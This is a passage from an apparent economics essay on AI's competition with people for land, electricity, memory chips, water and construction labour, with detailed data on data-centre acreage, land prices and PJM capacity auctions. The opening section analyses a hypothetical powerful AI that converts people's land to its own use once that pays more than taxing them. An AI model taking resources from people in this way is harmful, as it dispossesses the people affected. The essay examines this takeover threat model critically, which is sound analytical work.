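| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
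| 20 | 3 | 17 | 6 | No |

In the first row, people would be worth keeping even if converting the land were free. In the second, the AI gives up 11 a year by letting them stay. With a conversion cost of 3, keeping people stops being worthwhile once the yield in AI use passes 9. People could remain just as productive and still lose their protection, only because machines had become better at using the same land.

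Thompson does not include this choice among his payoffs. He assumes that an AI that takes everything earns less in later years than one that taxes people, which is true only if the AI has no better use for what they leave behind. In a footnote, he gives comparative advantage as a reason for the AI to leave zinc production to people, but he does not count the land, food and energy they need while making it.

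Thompson's patient ruler is less likely than an impatient one to plunder people's output, but it can be more likely to invest in replacing them. Suppose conversion has a one-time cost of 60. At a discount rate of 5%, this is equivalent to 3 a year, as in the table, and the AI converts. At a rate of 30%, it is equivalent to 18 a year. Converting would then yield only 2 a year after that cost, so the AI would keep taxing people.

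His other protections weaken for similar reasons. People who flee to a rival AI take their skills with them but leave their land behind. An AI that wanted the land would gain from their leaving, much as the Highland landlords did. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that competition among AIs would last, because small differences in intelligence could grow until one system dominated. They expect people's access to resources to suffer even if a balance of power between AIs lasted.

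Refusing to produce a good gives people bargaining power only if the good does not exist yet. Zinc ore is already in the ground, and sunlight arrives whether people work or not. Human miners and refiners can bargain by withholding their labour if the AI needs them, but not if robots can do the work.

Thompson comes closest to the problem in his conclusion, where he considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing from people but harms them while pursuing its goals. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them a stronger incentive to find the money. But a stronger incentive does not let them pay more. People who produce 10 and need 4 can offer at most 6 a year, and the AI would refuse if it gained 17 by converting their land.

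The AI could leave room for some people but not all. It might convert the best land first and leave people where machines were less useful, as the Sutherland estate moved families to waste land on the coast. How many people could survive there would depend on how much land the AI still had no better use for.

Punishment is the only one of Thompson's four protections that does not depend on people being worth keeping. If people can take back their land and leave the AI worse off for seizing it, it doesn't matter whether the land would yield 5 or 20 in AI use. But they have to keep that ability as AI becomes more powerful, and they have to remain willing to carry out the threat despite what they would lose by doing so.

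## How much land AI uses and what it pays for it

People could lose land to AI through purchase or by force, but most would notice only if AI took a lot of it. Data centres cover a tiny fraction of the United States today, but in the few places where their developers compete for land, they pay prices that farmers and home builders can rarely match.

### The land under today's data centres

Nobody keeps a complete record of how much land American data centres occupy. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that favours technological solutions, published an estimate in its Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. Its analysts compared power capacity with land area at the 428 sites in a public registry that reported both. Only 79 of those sites were operating.

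The median operating site has 0.58 acres per megawatt of capacity. The country's operating data centres have a capacity of 47,000 megawatts, so at that rate they occupy about 27,000 acres. Dividing the total acreage of the 79 sites by their total capacity gives 1.01 acres per megawatt, or about 47,000 acres nationally. The second figure is higher mainly because a few sites include large tracts for expansion.

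The higher figure is the better guide to how much land developers hold, because a median doesn't reflect how large the largest sites are. It could still be too low, because the registry lists the capacity that operating sites plan to reach, and some may not have reached it yet. But even 94,000 acres would be about 0.01% of America's roughly 880 million acres of farmland. Data centres also run websites, banking and much else, so AI's share is smaller.

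For 2035, the analysis uses a BloombergNEF forecast of 194,000 megawatts. The middle half of all sites, operating and planned, have between 0.33 and 1.11 acres per megawatt, which gives a total of 64,000 to 215,000 acres. A few very large tracts raise the average to 1.18 acres per megawatt, which would give a total of about 229,000 acres, still less than 0.03% of farmland. The American Farmland Trust estimates that development, mostly low-density housing, took 11 million acres of agricultural land between 2001 and 2016. At that pace, development takes 215,000 acres in less than four months.

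### Why other studies report much larger shares

Using satellite images, Graddy-Lovelace, Haque and Bradshaw (2026) report in *How AI data centers feed on farmland and the nation’s agricultural crisis* that nearly one in five data centres operating in late 2026 stand on land that was in agricultural use in 2008. Their full results are forthcoming. The version of their article on the news site Truthout adds that more than a third of the data centres now planned or under construction displace farmland.

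The Washington Post found that about 40% of the largest operating data centers stand on previously developed land and the rest on former farmland, shrubland and forest, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. Breakthrough Journal puts farmland's share at a third.

These findings measure how many data centres stand on farms, which is compatible with data centres covering a tiny share of the country's farmland. If a fifth of the 47,000 acres used to be farmland, data centres have replaced 9,400 acres of it, or about one acre in every 94,000. The real number may be higher, because sites on farms are probably larger than sites in cities, but it cannot exceed 47,000 acres.

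The shares also differ because the studies count different sites. Many older data centres are small buildings in cities, while new ones need large, flat tracts. The average campus has doubled in size since 2022, to 224 acres, according to Truthout. A 2008 baseline also includes land that had stopped being farmed before any data centre developer bought it.

The share of data centres in rural areas depends even more on the definition of "rural". The Daily Yonder's *Mapping rural data center development finds growing opposition* (2026) counts only counties outside metropolitan areas as rural and finds 12% of in-progress data centres there. The Pew Research Center puts 67% of planned data centres in rural areas, but it uses a different database and a Census Bureau definition that includes thinly populated land on the edges of metropolitan counties.

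Land with good soil is not always farmed, either. In Ilion, New York, more than 90% of the 100 acres around one proposed data centre counts as prime farmland, but the site is a former gun factory.

### Power plants and transmission lines

These figures leave out power plants and transmission lines outside the sites. The Christian Science Monitor's *Virginia data centers are running out of power* describes a planned 70-mile line that would cross Maryland farms, largely because data centres in Virginia need more electricity. A corridor 150 feet wide would cover about 1,270 acres, more than five average campuses. Farmers can often grow low crops under power lines, so they would not lose all of that land.

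Power plants for data centres could take up much more land than the data centres themselves. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) compared American counties from 2010 to 2024 and found that those with more data-centre floor area tended to add more generating capacity. The link is modest, at about 3 megawatts for each 2.7-fold increase in floor area, but it leaves out power plants in other counties.

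The amount of land needed to power data centres depends on the type of power plant. At the 10 watts per square metre assumed earlier for solar panels, a data centre that constantly used one megawatt would need about 25 acres of panels, compared with about one acre for the data centre itself. Supplying all 47,000 megawatts this way would take 1.2 million acres, or 0.13% of farmland. Today's data centres use far less land than this for power, because much of their electricity comes from gas and nuclear plants, which need less land to produce the same amount of power.

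### What developers pay

In November 2025, an affiliate of SDC Capital Partners, a data-centre investor, paid $615 million for 97 acres in Leesburg, Northern Virginia. The seller, JK Land Holdings, had paid $57 million for the land, mostly in 2021 (Williams, 2025, *Chuck Kuhn Sells Leesburg Land to Data Center Developer for $615 Million*). By the time of the sale, the site had approval for five data centres, and the electricity company Dominion had bought 13.3 acres next to it for $45 million to build a substation.

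SDC paid about $6.3 million an acre, so it must have expected the land to be worth at least that much in AI use, after subtracting the remaining cost of conversion. The previous owners had sold it for about $590,000 an acre. If we take that as the land's value in its old use, the conversion rule implies that the land would still have been worth converting if building had cost $5.8 million an acre more.

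The true margin over farming was probably larger, because the 2021 price was already about a hundred times the average for American cropland. It was close to the $589,000 per usable acre that another data-centre developer paid near Dulles airport in 2018 (GlobeSt, *Sentinel Data Centers Buys Washington Dulles Gateway*, 2018). The owners who sold in 2021 may have received something for the land's potential, but they missed most of the later rise. According to a consultant's report published by Virginia DHCD, the state's housing department, only one data-centre site in Northern Virginia sold for more than $2 million an acre in the second half of 2021, compared with eight of twelve a year later.

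Land that was never a farm can also be converted to AI use. Fairfax County's *Sale of County-Owned Land at 3721 Stonecroft Boulevard* records the county's agreement to sell 41.7 acres of a police training site for $166.8 million, or $4 million an acre. George Washington University sold a 122-acre campus to Amazon for about $427 million, four times its assessed value, according to Commercial Observer's *Amazon Pays $427M for 122-Acre NoVA Campus* (2026).

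Prices are lower outside Northern Virginia, but still far above what farming could justify. The figures for Texas below come from a Wall Street Journal report retold by Investor.bg, a Bulgarian business site:

| Place | Earlier price per acre | Price with data-centre demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $8,000 | Up to $150,000 | Truthout |
| Near Dallas, Texas | $20,000–40,000 | Over $350,000 in places | Investor.bg |
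| Leesburg, Virginia | About $590,000 | $6.3 million | Williams |

Developers pay the highest prices for sites that can get grid power soon, but they sometimes choose farmland because it is cheaper. The American Prospect's *Beating Back Data Centers* (2025) says that in Virginia, rezoning farmland costs a developer less than competing for industrial land.

Developers can afford these prices because land is a small part of their costs. Building a data centre costs $9 million to $15 million per megawatt, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. At one acre per megawatt, land at $150,000 an acre adds less than 2% to that cost. If the average price of cropland rose a hundredfold, from $6,020 to $602,000 an acre, land would still add only 4% to 7%. So if higher food prices made cropland more expensive, that would do little to stop developers from building data centres on it.

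The blogger Masley points out in *Data center land use issues are fake* that data centres earn more per unit of area than any other kind of building, and he sees this as a reason not to worry about their land use. As a result of these high earnings, data centres need little land in total, but farmers have almost no chance of outbidding them for a particular field.

The property firm Avison Young estimates that data-centre land purchases totalled about $6 billion in the first half of 2026, up 79% on a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *'We wish you’d die of a slow death'*, an article about threats to local officials. This total is a poor guide to how much land was bought, because $6 billion would buy a million acres of average cropland but fewer than 1,000 acres at the Leesburg price.

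### Whether data centres displace housing

American home builders say they are losing land to data centres. In *Servers Over Shelter*, the National Association of Home Builders claims that data-centre bidders will pay 30 to 50 times what developers are used to paying. The association compares recent deals with the median price of all land, which is about $125,000 an acre in Loudoun County, Virginia, and $93,750 in neighbouring Prince William County. It admits that these medians are not a perfect comparison for sites that are ready to build on.

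Carter Malloy, who runs the land-data company Acres.com, gives a much lower figure of about four times in an interview for *Data centers are paying about 4x what homebuilders pay for comparable land* (Lambert, 2026). His figure is more credible because it compares similar land and he sells data to both home builders and data-centre developers. But paying four times as much is still easily enough to outbid home builders for a site.

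The builder Toll Brothers planned about 1,300 apartments and townhouses on 108 acres in Ashburn, also in Loudoun County. Data Center Dynamics reports that it instead sold the land for $180 million to JK Land Holdings, which wanted it for data centres. To match that price, a builder would have had to spend about $138,000 on land for each planned home.

The builder Stanley Martin was preparing to build 516 homes in Bristow, in Prince William County. It had bought 270 acres for $51.3 million, and Amazon paid $700 million for 188 of those acres, according to CoStar News' *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (2025). A few kilometres away, the owner of a site with permission for another 250 homes sold it to a data-centre builder for $31 million.

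These three sites could have held about 2,070 homes, less than 3% of the region's housing shortage, which Investor.bg puts at more than 75,000 homes. Some might never have been built anyway, since Toll Brothers was still seeking approval. Other sites would add to the total, and the state legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were taking some land in Northern Virginia that could have held housing. But nobody seems to have measured how many homes the region has lost to data centres.

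Studies of house prices are inconclusive. WGCU's *As data centers spread, not all U.S. housing markets react the same* (2026) reports that the National Association of Realtors compared about 1,500 data centres with local property data and found no single pattern in home values. Many of the places that attract data centres already had high incomes and strong housing markets, which makes the data centres' effect hard to isolate. Ma cites other research in which house prices rose in counties with data centres, with weaker or negligible benefits in rural counties. Data centres can raise prices by bringing jobs and tax revenue as well as by taking building land, and tenants may pay more in either case.

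Construction can also strain housing without using residential land. In Abilene, Texas, where workers are building a huge data centre for the Stargate Project, a local estate agent told WGCU that the rentals and hotels were full. He put the median home price at $342,000, up from $250,000 six years earlier. House prices rose across the country over those years, so the full rentals are better evidence of a local shortage than the price increase.

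### Owners who refuse to sell

Some owners refuse offers far above what their land could earn from farming. Jacobs reports in *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* that a Wisconsin farmer rejected $80 million and that others have turned down more than $120,000 an acre. In Mason County, Kentucky, where a company wants about 2,000 acres, a landowner rejected an offer of many times what he had paid, and the buyer then invited him to name his price. The rural sociologist Mary Hendrickson explains that many farmers see keeping a farm intact as a duty to past and future generations.

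These cases show that a high price does not always lead to land being converted, but they don't show how often owners refuse. Farmers who turn down millions are more likely to make the news than those who quietly accept. Exame reports that during the first half of 2026, developers or brokers approached 26% of the Illinois farm managers in one survey, but it does not report how many deals followed. The Texas agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, says developers sometimes offer ten times what the land is worth, and that farmers find such offers hard to turn down.

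Refusing to sell may also just send the developer to another farm. A refusal has more effect when a project needs many adjoining properties. In one Ashburn neighbourhood, a developer reportedly offered about $4.4 million an acre for the whole area, and Northern Virginia Magazine reports that the sale depended on every homeowner agreeing. If 100 owners decided independently and each was 99% likely to accept, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 37%. But the government can force a sale for public use through eminent domain, and landowners in Mason County say the local utility has raised that possibility.

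Farmers who rent their land cannot refuse its sale. Cheyenne Buerger, a Texas farmer, rented some of his land from an owner who sold 600 acres for a Google data centre. The Texas Tribune reports that Buerger had 60 days to finish his crop and leave. According to Truthout, farmers lease nearly 40% of American farmland.

### How many doublings would it take?

Data centres could still need a lot of land eventually if their number keeps growing. One per cent of American farmland is 8.8 million acres, 187 times the 47,000 acres they use now. Their acreage would have to double about 7.5 times to equal 1% of farmland and about 10.9 times to equal 10%.

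Going from 47,000 megawatts now to BloombergNEF's 194,000 in 2035 means growth of about 17% a year, or a doubling every 4.4 years. For a much faster case, we can use 45%, the rate at which output grows in Hanson's model once machines replace workers. Capacity then doubles in less than two years. The table assumes that every new site takes farmland and that land per megawatt stays the same:

| Share of farmland | Doublings | At 17% a year | At 45% a year |
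|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, data centres only | 7.5 | 33 years | 14 years |
| 10%, data centres only | 10.9 | 48 years | 20 years |
| 1%, with solar power | 2.9 | 13 years | 5 years |
| 10%, with solar power | 6.2 | 27 years | 12 years |

The first two rows are unrealistic without a huge expansion of electricity generation. At about one acre per megawatt, data centres on 1% of farmland would use roughly seven times the total US generating capacity in 2024, which Ma reports as 1.2 million megawatts. Much of the new generation would also need land, so if AI takes a large share of farmland, most of that land will probably be used for power plants.

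Losing 10% of farmland would not necessarily cause hunger. According to Breakthrough Journal, American agricultural output has more than doubled since 1948, while the land used for crops and pasture has shrunk by about a fifth. Output per acre has therefore grown by at least 1.2% a year. At that rate, farms could make up for the lost land in about nine years. But at the slower growth rate, AI's land use would double again in 4.4 years, taking another 10% of today's farmland, and three doublings from 10% would leave only a fifth of it. The loss would be difficult to reverse, because conversion is generally permanent, Higgins and Nelson warn in *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*.

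Data centres would take up land more slowly if sites became denser. As Meta expanded the plans for its Hyperion campus from about 2,000 to 5,000 megawatts, the site grew only from 2,250 to about 3,650 acres. If the whole industry followed this pattern, each doubling of capacity would add about 44% to the land under data centres, which would then take 63 years instead of 33 to reach 1% of farmland. But one campus is weak evidence for a trend lasting decades, and density could fall if developers build less capacity than planned on the land they have bought. Packing more computers onto a site also would not reduce the land needed for solar panels. That would require computers that use less power or power plants that need less land.

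Growth could also stop because AI companies run out of chips, electricity or paying customers. Or it could continue in places where nobody farms, such as deserts, the sea or orbit. Even free land would save data-centre developers less than 2% of construction costs in most places, so they would need another reason to build there, such as cheaper power or faster approval.

Solar developers are much more sensitive to the price of land. The 25 acres they need to supply one megawatt would cost about $150,000 at the average price of cropland, but $2.5 million if competition raised that price to $100,000 an acre. They can also build in deserts.

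## Whether AI and households compete for the same electricity and goods

Data centres occupy little land, but they already use enough electricity to raise some households' bills. They also compete with people for grid connections, memory chips and sometimes water. A shortage of any of these would protect people in the way Noah Smith hopes only if it held back AI without limiting what people can consume.

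### How much electricity data centres use

According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. They will use about 950 TWh in 2030, which is growth of about 14% a year. The IEA estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, so the extra 465 TWh would require the world to generate only about 1.4% more than it did that year.

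Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the places where they cluster. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts their share in the United States at 4.8% in 2025, and *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) cites a projection of 9% to 17% for 2030. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that the share in Ireland rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024 and could reach 31% by 2034.

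Under the American projection, the country's electricity supply would have to grow by 0.9% to 2.8% a year if everyone else's use stayed the same. Demand grew by 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, but by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019, so American power companies have little recent practice at expanding quickly.

Only some of this electricity runs AI, but that part is growing fastest. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. It rose even though the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. People are using AI more, and tasks such as making videos can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

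### How a capacity auction raises household bills

PJM runs the electricity grid for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants for the electricity they generate and also for being available when demand peaks. It buys this availability, called capacity, in auctions that it normally holds three years in advance.

PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve. Power plant owners then offer their capacity at various prices, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. PJM pays every owner whose offer it accepts the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer it needs.

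A small increase in expected demand can raise the total cost a lot. Suppose PJM needs 90 units of capacity, and the most expensive of them is offered at $50. PJM pays $50 for all 90, or $4,500. If new data centres raise the requirement to 100 units, and the owners of the last few plants ask for $300 a unit, PJM pays $300 for all 100, or $30,000. The cost of the 50 units that households need rises from $2,500 to $15,000, although their use hasn't changed.

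The actual prices come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year runs from June to May:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | $16.1 billion |
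| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | $16.4 billion |

PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold between 2024/25 and 2025/26. PJM changed how it measures the reliability of power plants that year, so data centres may not explain the whole jump.

Joseph Bowring, who runs PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the cost of PJM's latest capacity auction to data centres. For the last four auctions combined, he attributes $29.4 billion (46%) to them (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026).

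These figures call for caution. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, by Phillips, points out that the 38% was a preliminary estimate and that Bowring wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centres. Data centres also pay capacity charges themselves, so other customers bear only part of the $6.3 billion. Some utilities avoid the auction price because they own power plants or have long-term contracts. But the bill would have been much larger without the price cap. Phillips reports a PJM simulation in which the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72 and cost $29.7 billion.

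In the first half of 2026, including data centres in the capacity market added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of electricity, bringing the total to $114.50, according to Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its utility passed on this average increase in full. The actual amount depends on how utilities and state regulators divide the cost among customers.

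Data centres can also raise energy and transmission costs, which the $11.11 does not include. Wholesale costs rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour over the year. Energy accounted for $23.47 of that, mostly because of fuel prices and congested power lines. These figures don't show how much of the congestion data centres caused.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*, the data-policy researcher Ben Green claims that people who live near data centres often see their electricity bills at least double. PJM's averages do not support this. Wholesale costs rose by 50% from all causes, and they are only part of a household's bill, which also covers local wires and other services. Bills in particular towns could have risen faster, but Green gives no figures for them.

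### Why other studies find that data centres lower rates

Several studies have found that data centres and other large users did not raise household rates, or even lowered them. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so when more customers share it, each can pay less. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, which means that they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre then joins and uses another 250 million. The effect on the charge depends on how much the utility has to spend on new equipment:

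| Extra grid cost per year | Total grid cost | Charge per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 8 cents |
| $25 million | $125 million | 10 cents |
| $50 million | $150 million | 12 cents |

Crosier and colleagues summarise the evidence on how growing demand affects electricity prices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that prices fell, after inflation, in the American states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. Fast-growing states may differ in other ways that affect prices. In a working paper, the research institute EPRI and the company Watershed tried to isolate the effect of data centres, and estimated that data centres modestly reduced average household rates between 2015 and 2024.

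These findings are consistent with the PJM figures because they mostly describe years when the grid had spare capacity, like the first row of the table. PJM's capacity price was also still low in most of those years. EPRI and Watershed warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect, and the IEA expects new demand to lower prices where there is spare supply and raise them where there is none.

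In 2024, auditors for Virginia's state legislature found that data centres were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates. But the auditors also estimated that the investment needed for future demand, together with higher energy prices, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill, Marciniak reports. Even if data centres pay for their own power lines, their demand can still raise the price of electricity for everyone.

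### Why investors may build too little

High prices for capacity are supposed to attract new power plants. PJM's latest auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, and left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its target. PJM will therefore have a smaller reserve for emergencies, though this does not mean it expects blackouts. Most of the $16.4 billion will go to the owners of existing plants. Some of these plants may need the money to stay open, but the rest of the increase is scarcity rent, which is extra income that owners receive because capacity is short.

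PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32,000 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30,000 of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That is about 5,000 megawatts a year, almost ten times what the auction added.

In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blames an earlier shortfall on the surge in data centres and on supply-chain problems. It acknowledges that the price cap can discourage investment. According to the State of New Jersey's *AN INVESTIGATION OF PJMs CAPACITY MARKET* (2026), PJM also thinks one year of guaranteed payments is too short to secure enough supply. PJM therefore wants to buy the missing 6,831 megawatts under 15-year contracts, starting in March 2027.

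Investors also cannot be sure that all the data centres in the forecast will be built. In November 2026, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They argued that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

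Crosier and colleagues give another reason, which would apply even if turbines and permits were plentiful. A new power plant lowers the price of electricity, including the electricity its owner sells from older plants.

Their model uses figures for Texas. It begins with 63 gigawatts of supply and a wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. At that price, households and ordinary businesses want 55 gigawatts and data centres want 8. Ordinary demand then grows by 3% a year, while data centres add about 6 gigawatts a year. The price adjusts until demand equals supply. At a price P, users take the following fractions of what they would take at $30:

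Households and ordinary businesses: (70 − P) / 40

Data centres: ((150 − P) / 120)²

At $48, ordinary users would buy 45% less electricity than they wanted at $30, while data centres would buy only 28% less. In a shortage, data centres get a larger share of the electricity because they are more willing to pay the higher price.

If nobody added supply, the price would double to $60 in ten years. If builders kept adding plants at the average pace of 2015–2025, about 5.8 gigawatts a year, the price would average $33.43 after six years. But if an investor in the model built the amount that earned the most, the price would reach $46 to $49.

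The investor holds back at first because adding a plant would reduce total revenue. The 63 gigawatts earn $1.89 million an hour. One more gigawatt would lower the price to about $29.34, so all 64 would earn $1.88 million. The investor would lose about $12,000 an hour, even if the new plant cost nothing. Building becomes worthwhile once demand has pushed up the price, and stops being worthwhile when enough plants are running.

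However, this investor owns all the supply in Texas. A newcomer with no other plants would earn about $29,000 an hour from the same gigawatt, and the fall in other owners' earnings would not affect it. Competition should therefore bring the price closer to the cost of new plants, so the model probably overstates how much owners would hold back from building. Real markets fall between monopoly and full competition. PJM's latest auction failed its competition test, which checks whether the market could meet demand without a few large suppliers. PJM then limited the prices that owners of existing plants could ask for, but this does not make them build new ones.

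The model also assumes that households and ordinary businesses would stop using electricity altogether at $70 per megawatt-hour. PJM's average energy price in the first half of 2026 was $72.54, and its customers still used electricity. People will pay much more for electricity than the model assumes, so in a shortage they would lose less of it than the model predicts, but their bills would rise further. The model helps explain why supply can lag behind demand, but its price forecasts deserve little weight.

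### The queue for grid connections in West London

A place can have enough power plants and still be unable to supply new customers. In West London, data centres cluster along the M4 motorway, particularly in the boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow. From 2022, some housing developers there learned that they might have to wait until 2037 to connect new homes to the electricity grid, according to a London Assembly report that Marciniak cites.

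The grid companies allocated connections in the order people applied. Suppose a substation has room for another 100 megawatts. A data centre applies for 90, and then two housing developers each apply for 10, enough for 5,000 homes at 2 kilowatts per home. The first developer gets a connection and the second has to wait for a new substation, perhaps for years. If the data centre had applied last, all 10,000 homes could have gone ahead, and the data centre could still have had 80 megawatts.

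The conversion rule for land does not apply here, because nobody bids for a place in the grid connection queue. In an auction, housing developers might even have outbid data centres. In this example, a megawatt serves 500 homes, so if each year of delay costs the developer £5,000 per home, the developer loses £2.5 million a year per megawatt. It would outbid a data centre that loses £2 million a year per megawatt by waiting. The delays are therefore poor evidence that AI can outbid people for electricity, though they do show that AI can delay people's access to it.

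Homes can also be kept waiting for capacity that is reserved but unused. The IEA notes that data centres often ask for larger connections than they need at first and add computers gradually. If the data centre with 90 megawatts used only 40 in its early years, the other 50 could supply 25,000 homes.

Data centres, population growth, other development, and the switch to electricity for heating and transport all helped cause the shortage. Marciniak does not estimate how much each contributed, but some homes would probably have faced delays without any data centres.

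Homes and computers compete for grid connections because a substation's capacity can go to either. Engineers can eventually remove this limit by building more substations and lines, but a wait from 2022 to 2037 is long enough to affect where a generation of people can live. Residents who already have a connection keep it, so the wait harms people who need new homes and anyone whose rent rises because builders cannot supply those homes.

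### Memory chips

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. Phones and computers use simpler memory, but manufacturers make both from the same kind of silicon disc, called a wafer, with much of the same equipment. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up more of a wafer than a gigabyte of the simpler kind, so when a manufacturer moves wafers to AI memory, phone makers lose more gigabytes than AI companies gain.

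Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a day, and each wafer can be made into 6,000 gigabytes of phone memory or 2,000 gigabytes of AI memory. If the factory switches 30 of those wafers from phone memory to AI memory, its daily output of phone memory falls from 600,000 gigabytes to 420,000, and AI companies get only 60,000 gigabytes.

The factory's owner chooses what to make by comparing the revenue from each wafer. At $3 a gigabyte, a wafer of phone memory sells for $18,000. If AI memory sells for $12 a gigabyte, the same wafer brings in $24,000. Assuming processing costs are equal, the owner will keep moving wafers to AI until phone memory is scarce enough to sell for $4 a gigabyte.

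An $800 phone with 12 gigabytes would then cost $12 more to make, or 1.5% of its price, while a $100 phone with 4 gigabytes would cost $4 more, or 4%. As with food, the increase affects the poorest buyers most.

The recent shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed over about six months, and the IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Memory makers can end it by building more factories but, as with the investor in power plants, the added supply would lower the price of everything they sell.

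AI and households compete for memory chips as well as electricity, but people can survive much longer with an old phone than without heating or food. A memory shortage also slows the growth of AI, and with it the demand for land and power, so while it lasts it comes fairly close to what Smith hopes for. The closest to an AI-specific limit may be advanced packaging, the process that joins AI processors to their memory, because households have little other use for it. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists both memory and packaging among the bottlenecks slowing data centre construction.

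### Water

Data centres can use water for cooling, so they sometimes compete with residents for a local supply. In Cerrillos, part of Santiago, Chile, Google planned a data centre that residents feared would worsen a drought. In February 2024 a court partly annulled the project's approval and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the aquifer beneath the city. Google withdrew the design and said it would submit an air-cooled one, Marciniak reports.

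Data centres and households can draw on the same limited water supply, and a drained aquifer can take a long time to refill. People have no substitute for water, but data centres can be cooled with air instead. Air cooling generally takes more electricity, so avoiding competition for water can add to the competition for power.

### Whether the competition for electricity would last

Electricity is the most important of these inputs because people need it and data centres have no substitute for it. In the United States, some companies are building gas power plants next to their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but this means they compete with utilities for gas turbines. The IEA estimates that such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses in order to be reliable. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and buyers now wait five to seven years, according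 to Crosier and colleagues.

The supply of electricity can grow, unlike the supply of land in a given place. Over a decade or so, manufacturers can expand turbine factories, and utilities can add solar panels and batteries. As long as supply can expand this way, the price of electricity should not stay far above the cost of power from a new plant. The present shortage in PJM should therefore be temporary, although households pay for it in the meantime.

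A shortage could return, or never end, if AI kept growing faster than the supply. The table starts from the IEA's 950 TWh in 2030 and compares its projected growth rate with the 45% from Hanson's model. It shows when data centres would use as much electricity as everyone else in the world uses now, about 32,000 TWh:

| Growth after 2030 | Time to reach 32,000 TWh | Electricity added in the last year |
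|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 26 years | 4,000 TWh |
| 45% a year | 9 years | 9,900 TWh |

The United States now uses about 4,200 TWh a year. At 14% annual growth, the world would eventually have to add almost that much in a single year for data centres alone, but it would have until the 2050s to prepare. At 45%, it would have to add more than twice as much before 2040. Power companies have never expanded supply nearly this fast. Without robots that could build power plants very quickly, data centres would either grow more slowly or take electricity from other users.

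The IEA thinks shortages of chips, turbines and grid equipment make faster growth before 2030 less likely. Some of these shortages hold back AI much more than households, so they give people a little of the protection Smith describes. But companies are investing heavily to end them, and the IEA thinks electricity demand could be higher after 2030 if they succeed. More chips would then increase competition for power, and also for land if that power came from solar panels.

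## Which workers AI construction draws in, and from where

Building data centres, power plants and chip factories requires electricians, pipefitters and engineers who could also work on homes, schools and hospitals. If AI companies hire these people away, other projects cost more or have to wait. But if they hire people who were unemployed or in worse-paid jobs, construction can raise incomes without taking much from anyone else. The outcome depends largely on how quickly new workers can learn the trades.

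### How training affects the competition for electricians

Suppose a region has 1,000 electricians, who each earn $60,000 a year wiring homes and public buildings. A company then needs 200 electricians to build data centres. For every 1% that pay rises, home builders and public bodies hire 10 fewer. The outcome depends on how many newly trained electricians are ready to start:

| New electricians | Pay | Electricians left for homes and public buildings |
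|---|---|---|
| None | $72,000 | 800 |
| 100 | $66,000 | 900 |
| 200 | $60,000 | 1,000 |

In the first row, pay has to rise until other employers give up 200 electricians. A school district with $6 million for electrical work can then hire 83 electricians for a year instead of 100, so it has to build less or wait. In the last row, other employers keep all their electricians. If the 200 newcomers used to earn $40,000 in warehouses, each gains $20,000 a year, and the main loss to everyone else is the warehouse work the newcomers no longer do.

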